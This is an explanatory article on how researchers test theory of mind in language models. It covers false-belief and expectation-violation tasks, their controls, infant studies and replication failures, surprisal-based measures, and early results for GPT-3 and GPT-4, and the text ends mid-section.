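# Testing theory of mind in language models with false-belief and expectation-violation tasks

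## What do false-belief tasks test, and how are they given to a language model?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others, and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. Psychologists most often test it with a false-belief task. They tell a short story, or act one out with dolls, in which a character holds a mistaken belief, and then ask what the character will do. The right answer is based on what the character believes, not on what is true. Children usually answer wrongly at age three and correctly at age five.

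Since 2022 researchers have given written versions of these tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Strong models often answer correctly, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the models can track beliefs. Others favour a shallow-pattern explanation, in which a model gets the right answer from surface cues or memorised story templates without tracking beliefs. There is reason to suspect this, because language models learn from text that discusses the task. Bloom and German (2000) noted in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* that psychologists had already written hundreds of articles and chapters about it.

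### From chimpanzees to false beliefs

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in their work with chimpanzees. They applied it to any creature that attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can predict what others will do.

Premack and Woodruff tested a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a person in a cage trying to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They proposed that she had attributed a purpose to the actor (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge (he knows how to get them).

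Premack and Woodruff also set out simpler explanations for Sarah's choices. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, but they could rule this out because every object appeared in every scene. She might have recognised a sequence from her own life and picked the picture that completed it. Or she might have picked what she would do herself in the actor's place, without inferring anything about what he knew. They conceded that they could not tell from the experiment which explanation was right.

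Three philosophers, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, wrote commentaries on the paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), each independently recommended focusing on beliefs, particularly false ones. Bloom and German use an example to show why testing with true beliefs proves little. An animal knows there is chocolate in a basket and watches another animal search for food. The first animal may expect the second to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what the second believes.

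Suppose one observer always predicts that a character will go where an object is, and another always predicts that the character will go where the character believes it is. Their predictions differ only when the belief is false, so a test with a true belief can't tell the two observers apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a second problem with true beliefs. They usually rest on visible evidence, such as the sight of food going into a container, and an animal can learn to associate that sight with an outcome without any notion of belief.

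Dennett sketched a test that distinguishes *b* from *r*. A chimpanzee watches an experimenter leave the key to a "banana locker" in Box A. Then the chimpanzee, but not the experimenter, sees Sneaky Pete move the key to Box B. If the chimpanzee attributes beliefs, it should expect the experimenter to go to Box A. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, similarly proposed letting the chimpanzee see someone turn a key while the actor is looking the other way.

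Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) point out that Dennett wanted a natural and preferably wordless test rather than an interview, and that his model was the puppet show. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he believes is inside it, and the children watching, who know she isn't, squeal with delight. Studies that measure how long infants look at a surprising event are closer to this idea than the spoken tasks that became standard.

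### The child tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the argument into a test for children in 1983. Their story is an unexpected-transfer task: someone moves an object while a character is away. Written out as a language model might receive it, it goes like this:

> Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out to the playground. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard. Maxi comes home and wants his chocolate. Where will he look for it?

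The correct answer is the blue cupboard. According to the study's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, no child aged three to four pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, while 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did. A child who pointed at random between two places would be right both times about a quarter of the time, so a score of zero does not look like guessing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind* describes the same pattern worldwide, with younger children consistently naming the place where the object really is and older children consistently naming the place where the character left it.

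Wimmer and Perner also checked whether a correct answer was part of a wider understanding of the character's mind. They continued the story so that the character wanted either to deceive an opponent or to tell a friend the truth. If Maxi believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard when it is really in the green one, he will send a rival to the green cupboard, accidentally giving away the true location, and a friend to the empty blue one. Of the children who had answered the first question correctly, 85% also worked out where he would send the other person, regardless of their age.

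Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the Maxi story in 1985 to use it with autistic children, who did worse on it than other children of the same mental age. In their version, which has the same structure, Sally puts an object in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and Sally comes back. This Sally-Anne task became the standard version.

The unexpected-contents task instead creates a false belief with a container that holds something other than its appearance or label suggests. An essay in Boston Review describes one version, in which an adult shows a child a crayon box and asks what is inside. Every child says crayons. The adult opens the box to show that it holds ribbons, closes it again, and asks what the child had thought was in it. Three-year-olds claim they had thought it was ribbons all along. So these children have difficulty with their own false beliefs,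 even from moments before, as well as with other people's. In another version, the adult asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think is in the box. Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022) note in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs* that children typically fail both the transfer and the contents tasks before they are four or five.

Versions for language models replace the container's appearance with a written label. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give the example of a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. A character who has read the label but not opened the bag should believe it contains chocolate.

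A second-order belief is a belief about another person's belief. Two extra sentences turn the Maxi story into a test of it:

> On his way out, Maxi looks back through the window and sees his mother move the chocolate. She does not notice him. Where does his mother think Maxi will look?

Maxi knows that the chocolate is in the green cupboard and will look there. His mother doesn't know that he knows, so she expects him to look in the blue one. The answer to the question is therefore the blue cupboard, even though Maxi has no false belief about the chocolate. Perner and Wimmer's 1985 study, *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*, tested children aged five to ten on such beliefs about beliefs. Researchers can add more layers (she thinks that he thinks that she thinks), and each raises the order by one. Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

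### What the control questions rule out

A child may answer "blue" without understanding what Maxi believes, because they never noticed the move. A child who answers "green" may have forgotten where the chocolate started. Experimenters therefore add two questions. The reality question, "Where is the chocolate now?", tests whether the child registered the move. The memory question, "Where was the chocolate at the beginning?", tests whether the child still remembers the first location. Forgetting accounted for few of the failures in Wimmer and Perner's study, where four- to six-year-olds who went wrong misremembered the first location only about 20% of the time.

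The true-belief control is a matched story in which the character sees the change:

> Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard. He watches his mother move it to the green cupboard, and then goes out to the playground. Maxi comes home and wants his chocolate. Where will he look for it?

Now the correct answer is green. The places, the people and the question are the same, and the only relevant difference is what Maxi saw. Five ways of picking an answer fare differently across the four questions:

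| Way of answering | False-belief story (correct: blue) | True-belief control (correct: green) | Reality question (correct: green) | Memory question (correct: blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the chocolate's present place | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Always name its first place | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Name the first place whenever the question is about Maxi, and otherwise answer correctly | right | wrong | right | right |
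| Name the first place if Maxi was out during the move, and otherwise answer correctly | right | right | right | right |
| Work out what Maxi saw and what he therefore believes | right | right | right | right |

The third row shows why the reality and memory questions are not enough. A respondent who has learned that these stories end with the character looking in the old place will pass everything except the true-belief control. A language model could plausibly have learned this pattern, since it may have read many such stories.

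People sometimes fail the true-belief control. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) found that children's difficulty with true-belief tasks disappeared when the tasks were modified, and concluded that the children did not lack the underlying ability. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) report in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that adults also find true-belief stories somewhat harder than false-belief ones. The human comparison group for their study answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly. Since people make errors on both versions, a model's occasional errors on either one do not show that it performs worse than people.

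These controls don't account for every demand of the task. Bloom and German note that a child also has to follow two characters through a narrative, see that Sally could not have observed the move, and understand that the question is where she *will* look, not where she *should* look. Difficulty with any of these may cause a failure. A chatbot could also confuse "will" with "should", because its developers have trained it to be helpful and telling Maxi where his chocolate is would be helpful.

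### Two criteria for a valid test

The psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed two criteria that a task must meet to count as a test of theory of mind. The "non-merging" criterion requires the respondent to attribute a mental state that differs from the respondent's own. The "mentalizing" criterion requires that no process simpler than theory of mind could explain success. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) applies both criteria to language models.

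The Maxi story meets the non-merging criterion because the reader knows that the chocolate is in the green cupboard, while Maxi believes that it is in the blue one. The true-belief control does not meet the criterion on its own, because the reader and Maxi agree, but it is useful when paired with the false-belief story.

The mentalizing criterion is much harder to satisfy, as the fourth row of the table shows. The rule "If Maxi was out during the move, name the first place" gives the right answer to every question without referring to belief. A three-year-old who has never heard such a story is unlikely to have learned this rule, so an experimenter can reasonably ignore it. A language model might have learned it, because its training text may contain thousands of stories that fit the rule.

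Hu and colleagues make the same point with the mirror test, in which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. A robot programmed only to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view would pass, but its success would have no bearing on whether the test works for children. On this view, whether a test meets the mentalizing criterion depends on who takes it as well as on the test itself, because a story that rules out the simple explanations for a child can leave them open for a machine. Whether any version of the task can rule them out for a language model is a separate dispute about the task's validity.

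### What a language model does with the story

A language model receives only text, and the text the experimenter supplies is called the prompt. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, *c*, it computes a probability P(*w* | *c*) for every possible next token *w*, and these probabilities add up to 1. To produce a reply, a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. De Haan and colleagues used zero wherever a model allowed it, so that others could repeat their results.

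Models differ in how they were trained to produce those probabilities. A base model is trained only to predict text, so if it is given the Maxi story and its question, it may well continue with another question, as a page of exercises would. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions, usually on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, so it will reply to the question. Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, largely by rewarding it for correct answers that a program can check.

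Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions across 17 models with public weights, but models with the same label can be trained differently. The researchers point out that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models learned from examples and preferences, while OLMo 2 and 3 also had a training stage with checkable rewards. Because each stage builds on the ones before it, a difference between a base model and a reasoning model reflects all the training in between.

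### Three ways to read an answer

A child answers a false-belief task by pointing or speaking. With a language model, the experimenter has to choose what counts as an answer, and that choice can change the score. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists a range of formats used in published tests. The most important here are completion, multiple choice and free text.

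**Completion probability.** The experimenter ends the prompt in mid-sentence:

> Maxi comes home and wants his chocolate. He thinks the chocolate is in the

The experimenter then compares the probabilities of "blue" and "green" and takes the more probable word as the model's answer. This method works on base models, and the experimenter doesn't have to interpret a reply. The ratio of the two probabilities, or its logarithm (the log odds), also shows how strongly the model favors one word over the other.

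But the comparison considers only two answers. If a model gives the correct answer, "blue", a probability of 0.04 and "green" 0.03, it scores as correct, although 93% of the probability lies on other words, such as "kitchen" or "same". Splitting words into tokens can also distort the comparison. If one of the locations is a cup, some of the probability of "cup" may belong to "cupboard". Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected for this so that each probability applied to the complete word.

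Word order can also affect the result. In the Maxi story the green cupboard comes last, so a model that favors recent words will fail and one that favors early words will pass, whether or not it tracks beliefs. To control for this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues used test items that Sean Trott and others wrote in 2023. There are 192 items, made up of 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence says that the character "thinks" or "goes to get" something, which location is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last. A completion test also takes the answer immediately, before a reasoning model has written any of the steps it was trained to write.

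**Multiple choice.** The experimenter adds options to the question:

> Where will Maxi look for the chocolate? (A) the blue cupboard (B) the green cupboard

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, and the format suits models whose makers do not release probabilities. But a model that picks at random gets half of the questions right. If the experimenter gives credit only when a model answers both the false-belief story and its true-belief control correctly, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Requiring correct answers to the reality and memory questions as well reduces this to one time in sixteen. A model may also favour option A, or whichever option comes first, so experimenters need to swap the order. The model can also see from the options that the answer is one of two cupboards, which it would have to work out from an open question. True-or-false questions have the same weaknesses,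 except that the model may favour "true" instead of option A.

In the free-text format, the experimenter asks the question and the model writes its own answer. This format comes closest to the interview with a child and to the way people use chatbots, and it leaves room for a chain of thought. But the answers are harder to score. "He'll look in the blue cupboard, but it's in the green one" is correct, yet a program that counts any mention of "green" as an error will mark it wrong. "Where he left it" is also correct but names neither colour. Human readers or a second language model can judge such replies, but their mistakes will affect the score.

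De Haan and colleagues used this format for the Sally-Anne task. They told the models to answer accurately and in few words, asked the reality question, and then asked about the character's belief with the first question still in the prompt. If a model did not show its reasoning, they also asked why the character believed this. They scored both the location and the explanation, and gave partial credit when the reasoning came close or when a model reversed its answer on being asked why. An explanation makes a lucky guess easier to spot, but as they acknowledge, earlier research had found that a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its answer. The order of the questions may also have affected the results, since the prompt already contained the true location as an answer when they asked the belief question.

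One safeguard is to test a model on the same story in several formats. ToMChallenges, a benchmark included in the review by Sarıtaş and colleagues, uses true-or-false questions, completions and open questions. Maxi's belief is the same in every format, so if a model answers "blue" in one and "green" in another, the format affected at least one of the answers.

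## How does violation of expectation reveal what an infant or a model expects?

A violation of expectation is an event that contradicts a prediction. Psychologists use such events to study infants who are too young to answer questions. If an infant is more surprised when a woman reaches into a yellow box than when she reaches into a green one, the infant probably expected her to reach into the green box. Baillargeon, Scott and He's *False-belief understanding in infants* (2010) distinguishes these spontaneous-response tasks from elicited-response tasks such as the Maxi story, in which an adult asks the child directly about a belief.

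Researchers use "violation of expectation" in three ways. In infant studies, it is a method of inferring surprise from behaviour, usually from how long the infant looks. In studies of AI models, it is a method of computing surprise from the model's own predictions. It can also mean a signal from which a system learns. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe evidence that infants explore and learn differently after a surprising event, and some researchers have tried to make language models learn from wrong predictions about their users. This third use is separate because a model can make a large prediction error during a test without learning from it.

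### Looking time

In a typical study, the experimenter shows the infant a scene several times to make it familiar. The infant then sees a test event that either fits or violates an expectation, and the experimenter times how long the infant looks. Researchers interpret longer looking as surprise. Perez and Feigenson give the example that infants look longer when five objects added to five make five than when they make ten.

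The same method works for expectations about people. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants watched an actor repeatedly grasp one of two toys. The toys then swapped places. Infants looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy than when she reached for the same toy in its new place. They seem to have expected her to keep her goal rather than repeat her movement.

Researchers compare how long an infant looks at events that differ only in whether they break an expectation. A single looking time reveals little about what the infant expects, since an infant may look at a yellow box for a long time just because it is bright.

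### Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment

In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) applied the method to false beliefs. The infants first saw an actor play with a toy slice of watermelon and hide it in a green box opposite a yellow one. In two further trials, she reached into the green box as if to get the toy. Each infant then saw one of four events, which left the actor with a true or a false belief about where the toy was.

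| Condition | What the infant sees | Where the toy is | Where the actor believes it is | Reach that should surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, green | The actor watches the yellow box slide towards the green box and back | green | green | yellow |
| True belief, yellow | The actor watches the toy move to the yellow box | yellow | yellow | green |
| False belief, green | The toy moves to the yellow box while the actor cannot see | yellow | green | yellow |
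| False belief, yellow | The actor watches the toy move to the yellow box, but cannot see it move back | green | yellow | green |

Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes and stopped with her hand inside. There were 56 infants, seven for each combination of condition and reach. In all four conditions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she did not believe the toy was. The key statistical test is the interaction between belief and reach, which measures whether the effect of the reach depended on what the actor believed. The interaction was strong (F(1, 48) = 31.24, p < 0.0001), and it also held for the false-belief conditions alone.

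The four conditions rule out several simpler expectations. Infants who expected the actor to reach for the toy's real location would have shown the opposite pattern in both false-belief conditions. Infants who expected her to return to the box she had used before would have expected the wrong box whenever she believed the toy was in the yellow one. Nor did infants expect her to reach for whatever she had last watched, which in the first condition was the yellow box.

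The rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it disappear fits all the results. A similar rule lets a language model pass the Maxi story and its controls without tracking beliefs. Onishi and Baillargeon considered the first rule and gave two reasons for preferring their own account. They assumed that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of mental states, which is a theoretical commitment, not a result. They also cited their own experiments, then presented only at conferences, in which infants predicted an actor's search even though she had to infer the toy's location from clues. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman objected in the same year that infants might look longer because something in the scene is unusual, without attributing a belief to anyone.

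Later experiments support different explanations. In *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* (2019), Jin, Kim and colleagues moved a ball from a box to a cup while its owner was away. When she came back, a second person told her, "The ball is in the cup!" Infants then looked longer if she reached for the box, although she had last seen the ball there. The pattern did not hold when the second person said only "The ball and the cup!" This is evidence against the last-seen rule, because infants who followed it would have expected her to reach for the box regardless of what she was told.

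In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the actor with a naive one before the test, and 16-month-olds still expected the newcomer to act on the first actor's belief. This result is harder to explain. Someone who understands beliefs should know that they belong to particular people, but the last-seen rule doesn't predict the result either, since the newcomer had not seen the object disappear.

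### Anticipatory looking and the replication failures

Looking time measures a reaction after an event. Other researchers record where infants look just before someone acts, which gives a more direct sign of what the infants predict. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra used this method with two-year-olds in 2007.

In their video, a woman sits behind a panel with two windows and a box below each. A puppet hides a ball in one of the boxes, a light and a sound come on, and the woman reaches through the window above that box. After two such trials, she turns away, and the puppet removes the ball from the scene. She turns back, the light and sound come on again, and an eye tracker records which window the child looks at first. Because the ball is gone, a child cannot find the right answer by looking where the ball really is. The woman should expect the ball on the right in one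 version and on the left in the other. Most of the 20 children in the analysis looked at the correct window.

Variants of the task gave some of the strongest evidence for early belief attribution. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes one in which 18-month-olds first tried on a blindfold. Half wore an opaque one, and half wore one that looked opaque but was see-through. The actor then wore the same blindfold while the puppet removed the object. Only infants who had worn the opaque blindfold expected her to act on a false belief. Both groups saw the same scene, so a rule about outward behaviour could not easily explain why their expectations differed.

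But the original result did not replicate. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. The team included two of the original researchers and used the original video with one changed sound. After exclusions for inattention and similar problems, 90 children remained, and only 49 correctly anticipated the woman's reach on the second practice trial, when she had no false belief. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side in the false-belief test, about as many as would be expected by chance.

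Kampis and colleagues concluded that nobody should use the 2007 result as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs. They also said that their own result does not show that two-year-olds can't. If children do not anticipate even a simple reach, the test cannot show what they would predict about a mistaken person. The researchers pointed to an earlier study in which adults also failed to look at the correct place in one version of the task. Adults surely know where a mistaken person will search, so people can predict an action without looking where it will happen.

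Other teams reported failures to replicate with infants, children and adults. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies in 2018 and found that failed and partial replications outnumbered full ones. However, Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021), in *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, reproduced an earlier looking-time difference with seven-month-olds, but not with six-month-olds. A failure with one measure also doesn't show that another would fail, since *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports a dissociation between infants' looking times and their predictive gaze.

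### ManyBabies 2

Psychologists responded by pooling their laboratories in the ManyBabies 2 project, where supporters and critics of early belief attribution designed a study together. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's first results, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The team started with something simpler than false belief, the difference between knowing and not knowing where someone is.

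Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. Someone who tracks knowledge should look towards the hiding place before a knowledgeable chaser moves, but show a weaker preference or none when the chaser is ignorant. Adults showed this pattern. Toddlers looked towards the hiding place in both cases and, unexpectedly, did so more when the chaser was ignorant.

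One reading is that toddlers this young do not yet use what others know to predict their actions. That would count against claims that much younger infants track false beliefs, because understanding that someone doesn't know something seems easier than understanding that they are wrong. The other reading is that the video was flawed. Lucie Zimmer, a member of the team, suggests in her doctoral dissertation that the two conditions may have differed in timing or demanded too much of the toddlers. She finds this plausible because other kinds of experiment show that children in their second year respond to what people know.

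The second reading explains why toddlers might fail to tell the conditions apart, but without more detail it doesn't explain why they looked more at the hiding place when the chaser was ignorant, and neither does the first. ManyBabies 2 also did not repeat Onishi and Baillargeon's looking-time experiment, so it provides only indirect evidence about their conclusion. Whether infants track false beliefs remains unsettled, so infant results are a weak standard for judging a machine.

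### Surprise as a number

A machine has no looking time, so researchers need another measure of surprise. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, compared a video model's expectations before and after it received each frame. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

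D = Σ *q*(*z*) ln [*q*(*z*) / *p*(*z*)]

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability the model gave to a state *z* before the frame, *q*(*z*) is the probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all states. The divergence is zero if the frame doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a cube is under a falling plank. If the plank comes to rest at an angle and the probability rises to 0.95, the divergence is about 0.02. If the plank lands flat and the probability drops to 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76. Piloto and colleagues' model had 256 continuous variables instead of one yes-or-no state, but the principle is the same. They chose this measure because earlier work had found that it predicts how long people look.

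The researchers built pairs of videos that were identical except that one contained an impossible event, which always happened out of sight, for example behind a screen. They also trained the model on ordinary videos that ended like the impossible ones, so that an unusual final picture would not be surprising by itself. The videos covered five principles, such as that objects do not vanish and that solid objects do not pass through each other. When they trained a separate model for each principle, surprise was higher on average for the impossible videos for all five. A single model trained on all five principles showed this difference for four but not for containment, the principle that an object moves with its container.

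*Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2022) used the same measure to follow a model during training. At about three months, infants expect a block to stay up if it touches another block at all, and they don't take its shape into account until about a year. The model's surprise at violations grew fastest for the contact rule and slowest for the shape rule, which matches the order in which infants learn them.

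These experiments concern objects, but two benchmarks from 2021 apply the method to agents. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, shows a model a simple animated shape that repeatedly approaches one object. The model should then be more surprised if the shape goes to a different object. AGENT, by Tianmin Shu and colleagues, uses three-dimensional animations to test whether a model expects agents to act on stable preferences and take efficient routes. Neither benchmark includes an agent with a false belief.

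### When prediction error misleads

Many recent video models do not provide the probabilities that the Kullback–Leibler divergence needs, so researchers measure surprise as prediction error, the distance between the future the model predicted and the one it received. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tests this measure on a small model that learns to predict how a scene will change. The model's error rose significantly in three environments when an object jumped to a random place. When an object abruptly changed colour, which is also impossible, the rise was smaller and not significant. Prediction error can only reveal surprise at changes to things the model has learned to predict.

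Prediction error can even be higher for a possible event than for an impossible one. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested four models from the V-JEPA family, which predict a compressed representation of future video frames. For one matched pair of videos, three of the four models showed this reversal in the part of the picture where the videos differed. Xu and Cai suspect that the possible video contained movement that the impossible one lacked, and movement is hard to predict, but they have not tested this.

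They also found that the result depends on which part of the picture is measured. They compared the error averaged over the whole picture with the error in the region of the violation for 150 pairs, using an early version of a model trained on video from cameras worn by young children. The two measures gave different results for 43 pairs. In 19 of those, the model seemed to detect the impossible event only because of errors elsewhere in the picture.

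Averaging can also hide surprise in infants. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, a 2025 study, measured surprise by how much infants' pupils widened. In its false-belief scenes, 18-month-olds showed clear surprise for a fraction of a second when an object reappeared from an empty place, but the effect disappeared when the measurements were averaged over the full five seconds.

### Surprisal and log odds

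A language model predicts words, so its surprise is easier to locate than a video model's. The surprisal of a word *w* after a text *c* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

S(*w*) = −ln P(*w* | *c*)

A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and less probable words have higher surprisal. Surprisal is a special case of Piloto and colleagues' measure. Once the next word has appeared, its probability is 1 and every other word's is 0, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduces to ln(1 / P(*w* | *c*)), which is the surprisal. Developers train a base model by reducing its average surprisal on real text.

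Consider a new unexpected-transfer story that stops before its last word:

> Mia puts her ball in the box and goes outside. While she is out, Tom moves the ball to the basket. Mia comes back. She thinks the ball is in the

An expectation-violation test compares the surprisal of two endings, "basket" (the new location) and "box" (the original one). Subtracting one from the other gives

S(basket) − S(box) = −ln P(basket | *c*) + ln P(box | *c*) = ln [P(box | *c*) / P(basket | *c*)]

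The expression on the right is the log odds of the original location over the new one. If it is positive, the model assigns higher surprisal to the ending in which Mia thinks the ball is in the basket. A completion test scores the same quantity, because choosing the more probable word means choosing the less surprising ending. A completion-based false-belief test is therefore formally an expectation-violation test, even though the two methods come from different fields.

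In the true-belief control, Mia watches Tom move the ball before she goes outside. With invented probabilities, the two stories might give these results:

| Story | P(box) | P(basket) | Surprisal of "box" | Surprisal of "basket" | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| True belief | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 | −0.51 |

The model gives "box" odds of three to one when Mia missed the move, and "basket" odds of five to three when she saw it. Both answers are correct. The log odds of "box" differ by 1.61 between the two cases, which means the odds are five times higher when Mia missed the move.

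The value of 1.10 alone would not show that the model responds to Mia's belief. The model might favour "box" because it is the more common word or because it comes first in the story. A second model that scored 1.10 in both stories would pass the false-belief test, but its answer would not depend on what Mia saw, and the difference between its two scores would be zero.

A third model could score −0.30 and −1.91. It answers "basket" both times and so fails the false-belief test, but the difference is again 1.61. This model responds to what Mia saw, but a strong preference for "basket" hides the effect in its answers. If a model has a fixed preference *b* for one word, the log odds in each story are *b* plus the story's contribution, and subtracting one from the other removes *b*. Onishi and Baillargeon's interaction test removes fixed preferences in the same way, because infants who simply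 liked looking at the yellow box would do so whatever the actor believed.

The subtraction only works if the preference is the same in both stories. Rewriting a story so that Mia sees the move can change how often it mentions the basket, or how close that word is to the end, and either could change the odds. A difference between the conditions is also only a minimum requirement, because a model that followed the rule of naming the first place whenever the character was out during the move would produce it too.

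## How well have language models done on the classic tests?

Language models did badly on false-belief tasks in 2022. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, on ToMi, a set of unexpected-transfer stories that a program writes by combining people, objects and containers at random. The researchers asked the model 1,861 questions, each with two possible answers, and counted the one it gave the higher probability as its answer. When the prompt included some solved examples, the largest version of GPT-3 got 90–100% of the questions about the object's actual locations right. On the 1,342 questions about where a character would look, or would expect someone else to look, it never got more than 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

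GPT-3 could track the object, but not what anyone believed about it. With four examples in the prompt, it tended to name the object's latest location whether or not the character had seen the move.

Sap and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on SocialIQa, a set of 1,954 three-choice questions about everyday situations. The model scored 55%, more than 30 points below people. Larger versions did only slightly better than smaller ones, so the team doubted that size alone would bring models up to human level.

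### Kosinski's forty tasks

Four months later, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported far higher scores for newer models. Because the published stories might have been in the models' training data, Kosinski had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 20 new unexpected-contents tasks and 20 new unexpected-transfer tasks. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The model had to complete three sentences, about where the cat is, where John thinks it is and where he will look for it. Each story also had a reversed version, in which the basket and the box swap roles. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model completed all six sentences correctly.

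Davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from November 2022, solved 93% of the tasks, a result Kosinski compared with that of nine-year-olds. The version from January 2022 solved 70%, and the first in the series solved about 30%. All three had an estimated 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the improvement did not come from making the model larger.

These tasks had no true-belief controls. In the transfer stories, a model that always named the object's original location would have answered every belief question correctly. Kosinski added controls in later versions of the paper, first in an August 2023 revision retitled *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, and then in the published *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). The cat story has three controls. In one, John watches Mark move the cat. In another,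 John is away, but Mark phones to tell him about the move and John believes him. In the third, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back.

The false-belief story and its three controls make four scenarios, and reversing each one makes eight. In the 2024 version, each scenario had two sentences to complete, one about the cat and one about John, so a model had to get all 16 completions right to solve one task. Someone who tossed a coin for each completion would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts, compared with once in 64 under the first rule.

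A model that names the first place whenever the character was out during the move would also fail with the phone call included, because its answer would be the basket even though Mark has told John about the box. To pass without tracking beliefs, a model would need a longer rule, with an exception for characters who hear about the move.

| Version | Scenarios per task | davinci-002 (January 2022) | davinci-003 (November 2022) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Best score compared with |
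|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2 | 70% | 93% | not tested | nine-year-olds |
| August 2023 | 8 | 10% | 35% | 90% | seven-year-olds |
| 2024 | 8 | 5% | 20% | 75% | six-year-olds |

The scores also fell because Kosinski revised the stories on the advice of reviewers. The revisions alone lowered davinci-003's score from 90% (his later figure for the original tasks) to 60%, and the controls then lowered it to 20%. One revision was to the cat story, which first ended by saying that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". The later version leaves the model to work this out.

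GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% on the original tasks to 75% with the revised stories and the controls. It solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks but only 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks, the type that includes the Maxi story. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

The comparison with six-year-olds is rough. Kosinski took the children's average from a meta-analysis of 178 studies, which typically scored answers more leniently than he did. The first version of his paper equated a score of 70% with seven-year-olds, while the last equated 75% with six-year-olds. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still includes an early figure. It lists GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old and GPT-4 at that of a six- or seven-year-old, but GPT-3.5 ranks higher only because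 it took an easier test.

### Models against children

Comparing children and models is fairer when both answer the same questions. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) tested 11 models this way in late spring 2023, comparing them with 37 children aged seven to eight and 36 aged nine to ten. The younger children took first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories, seven short scenes in which someone says something that is not literally true. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets books and tells her parents she is happy with them. The older children took the Imposing Memory test, which has ten true-or-false questions about what characters think about each other's thoughts and twelve about plain facts.

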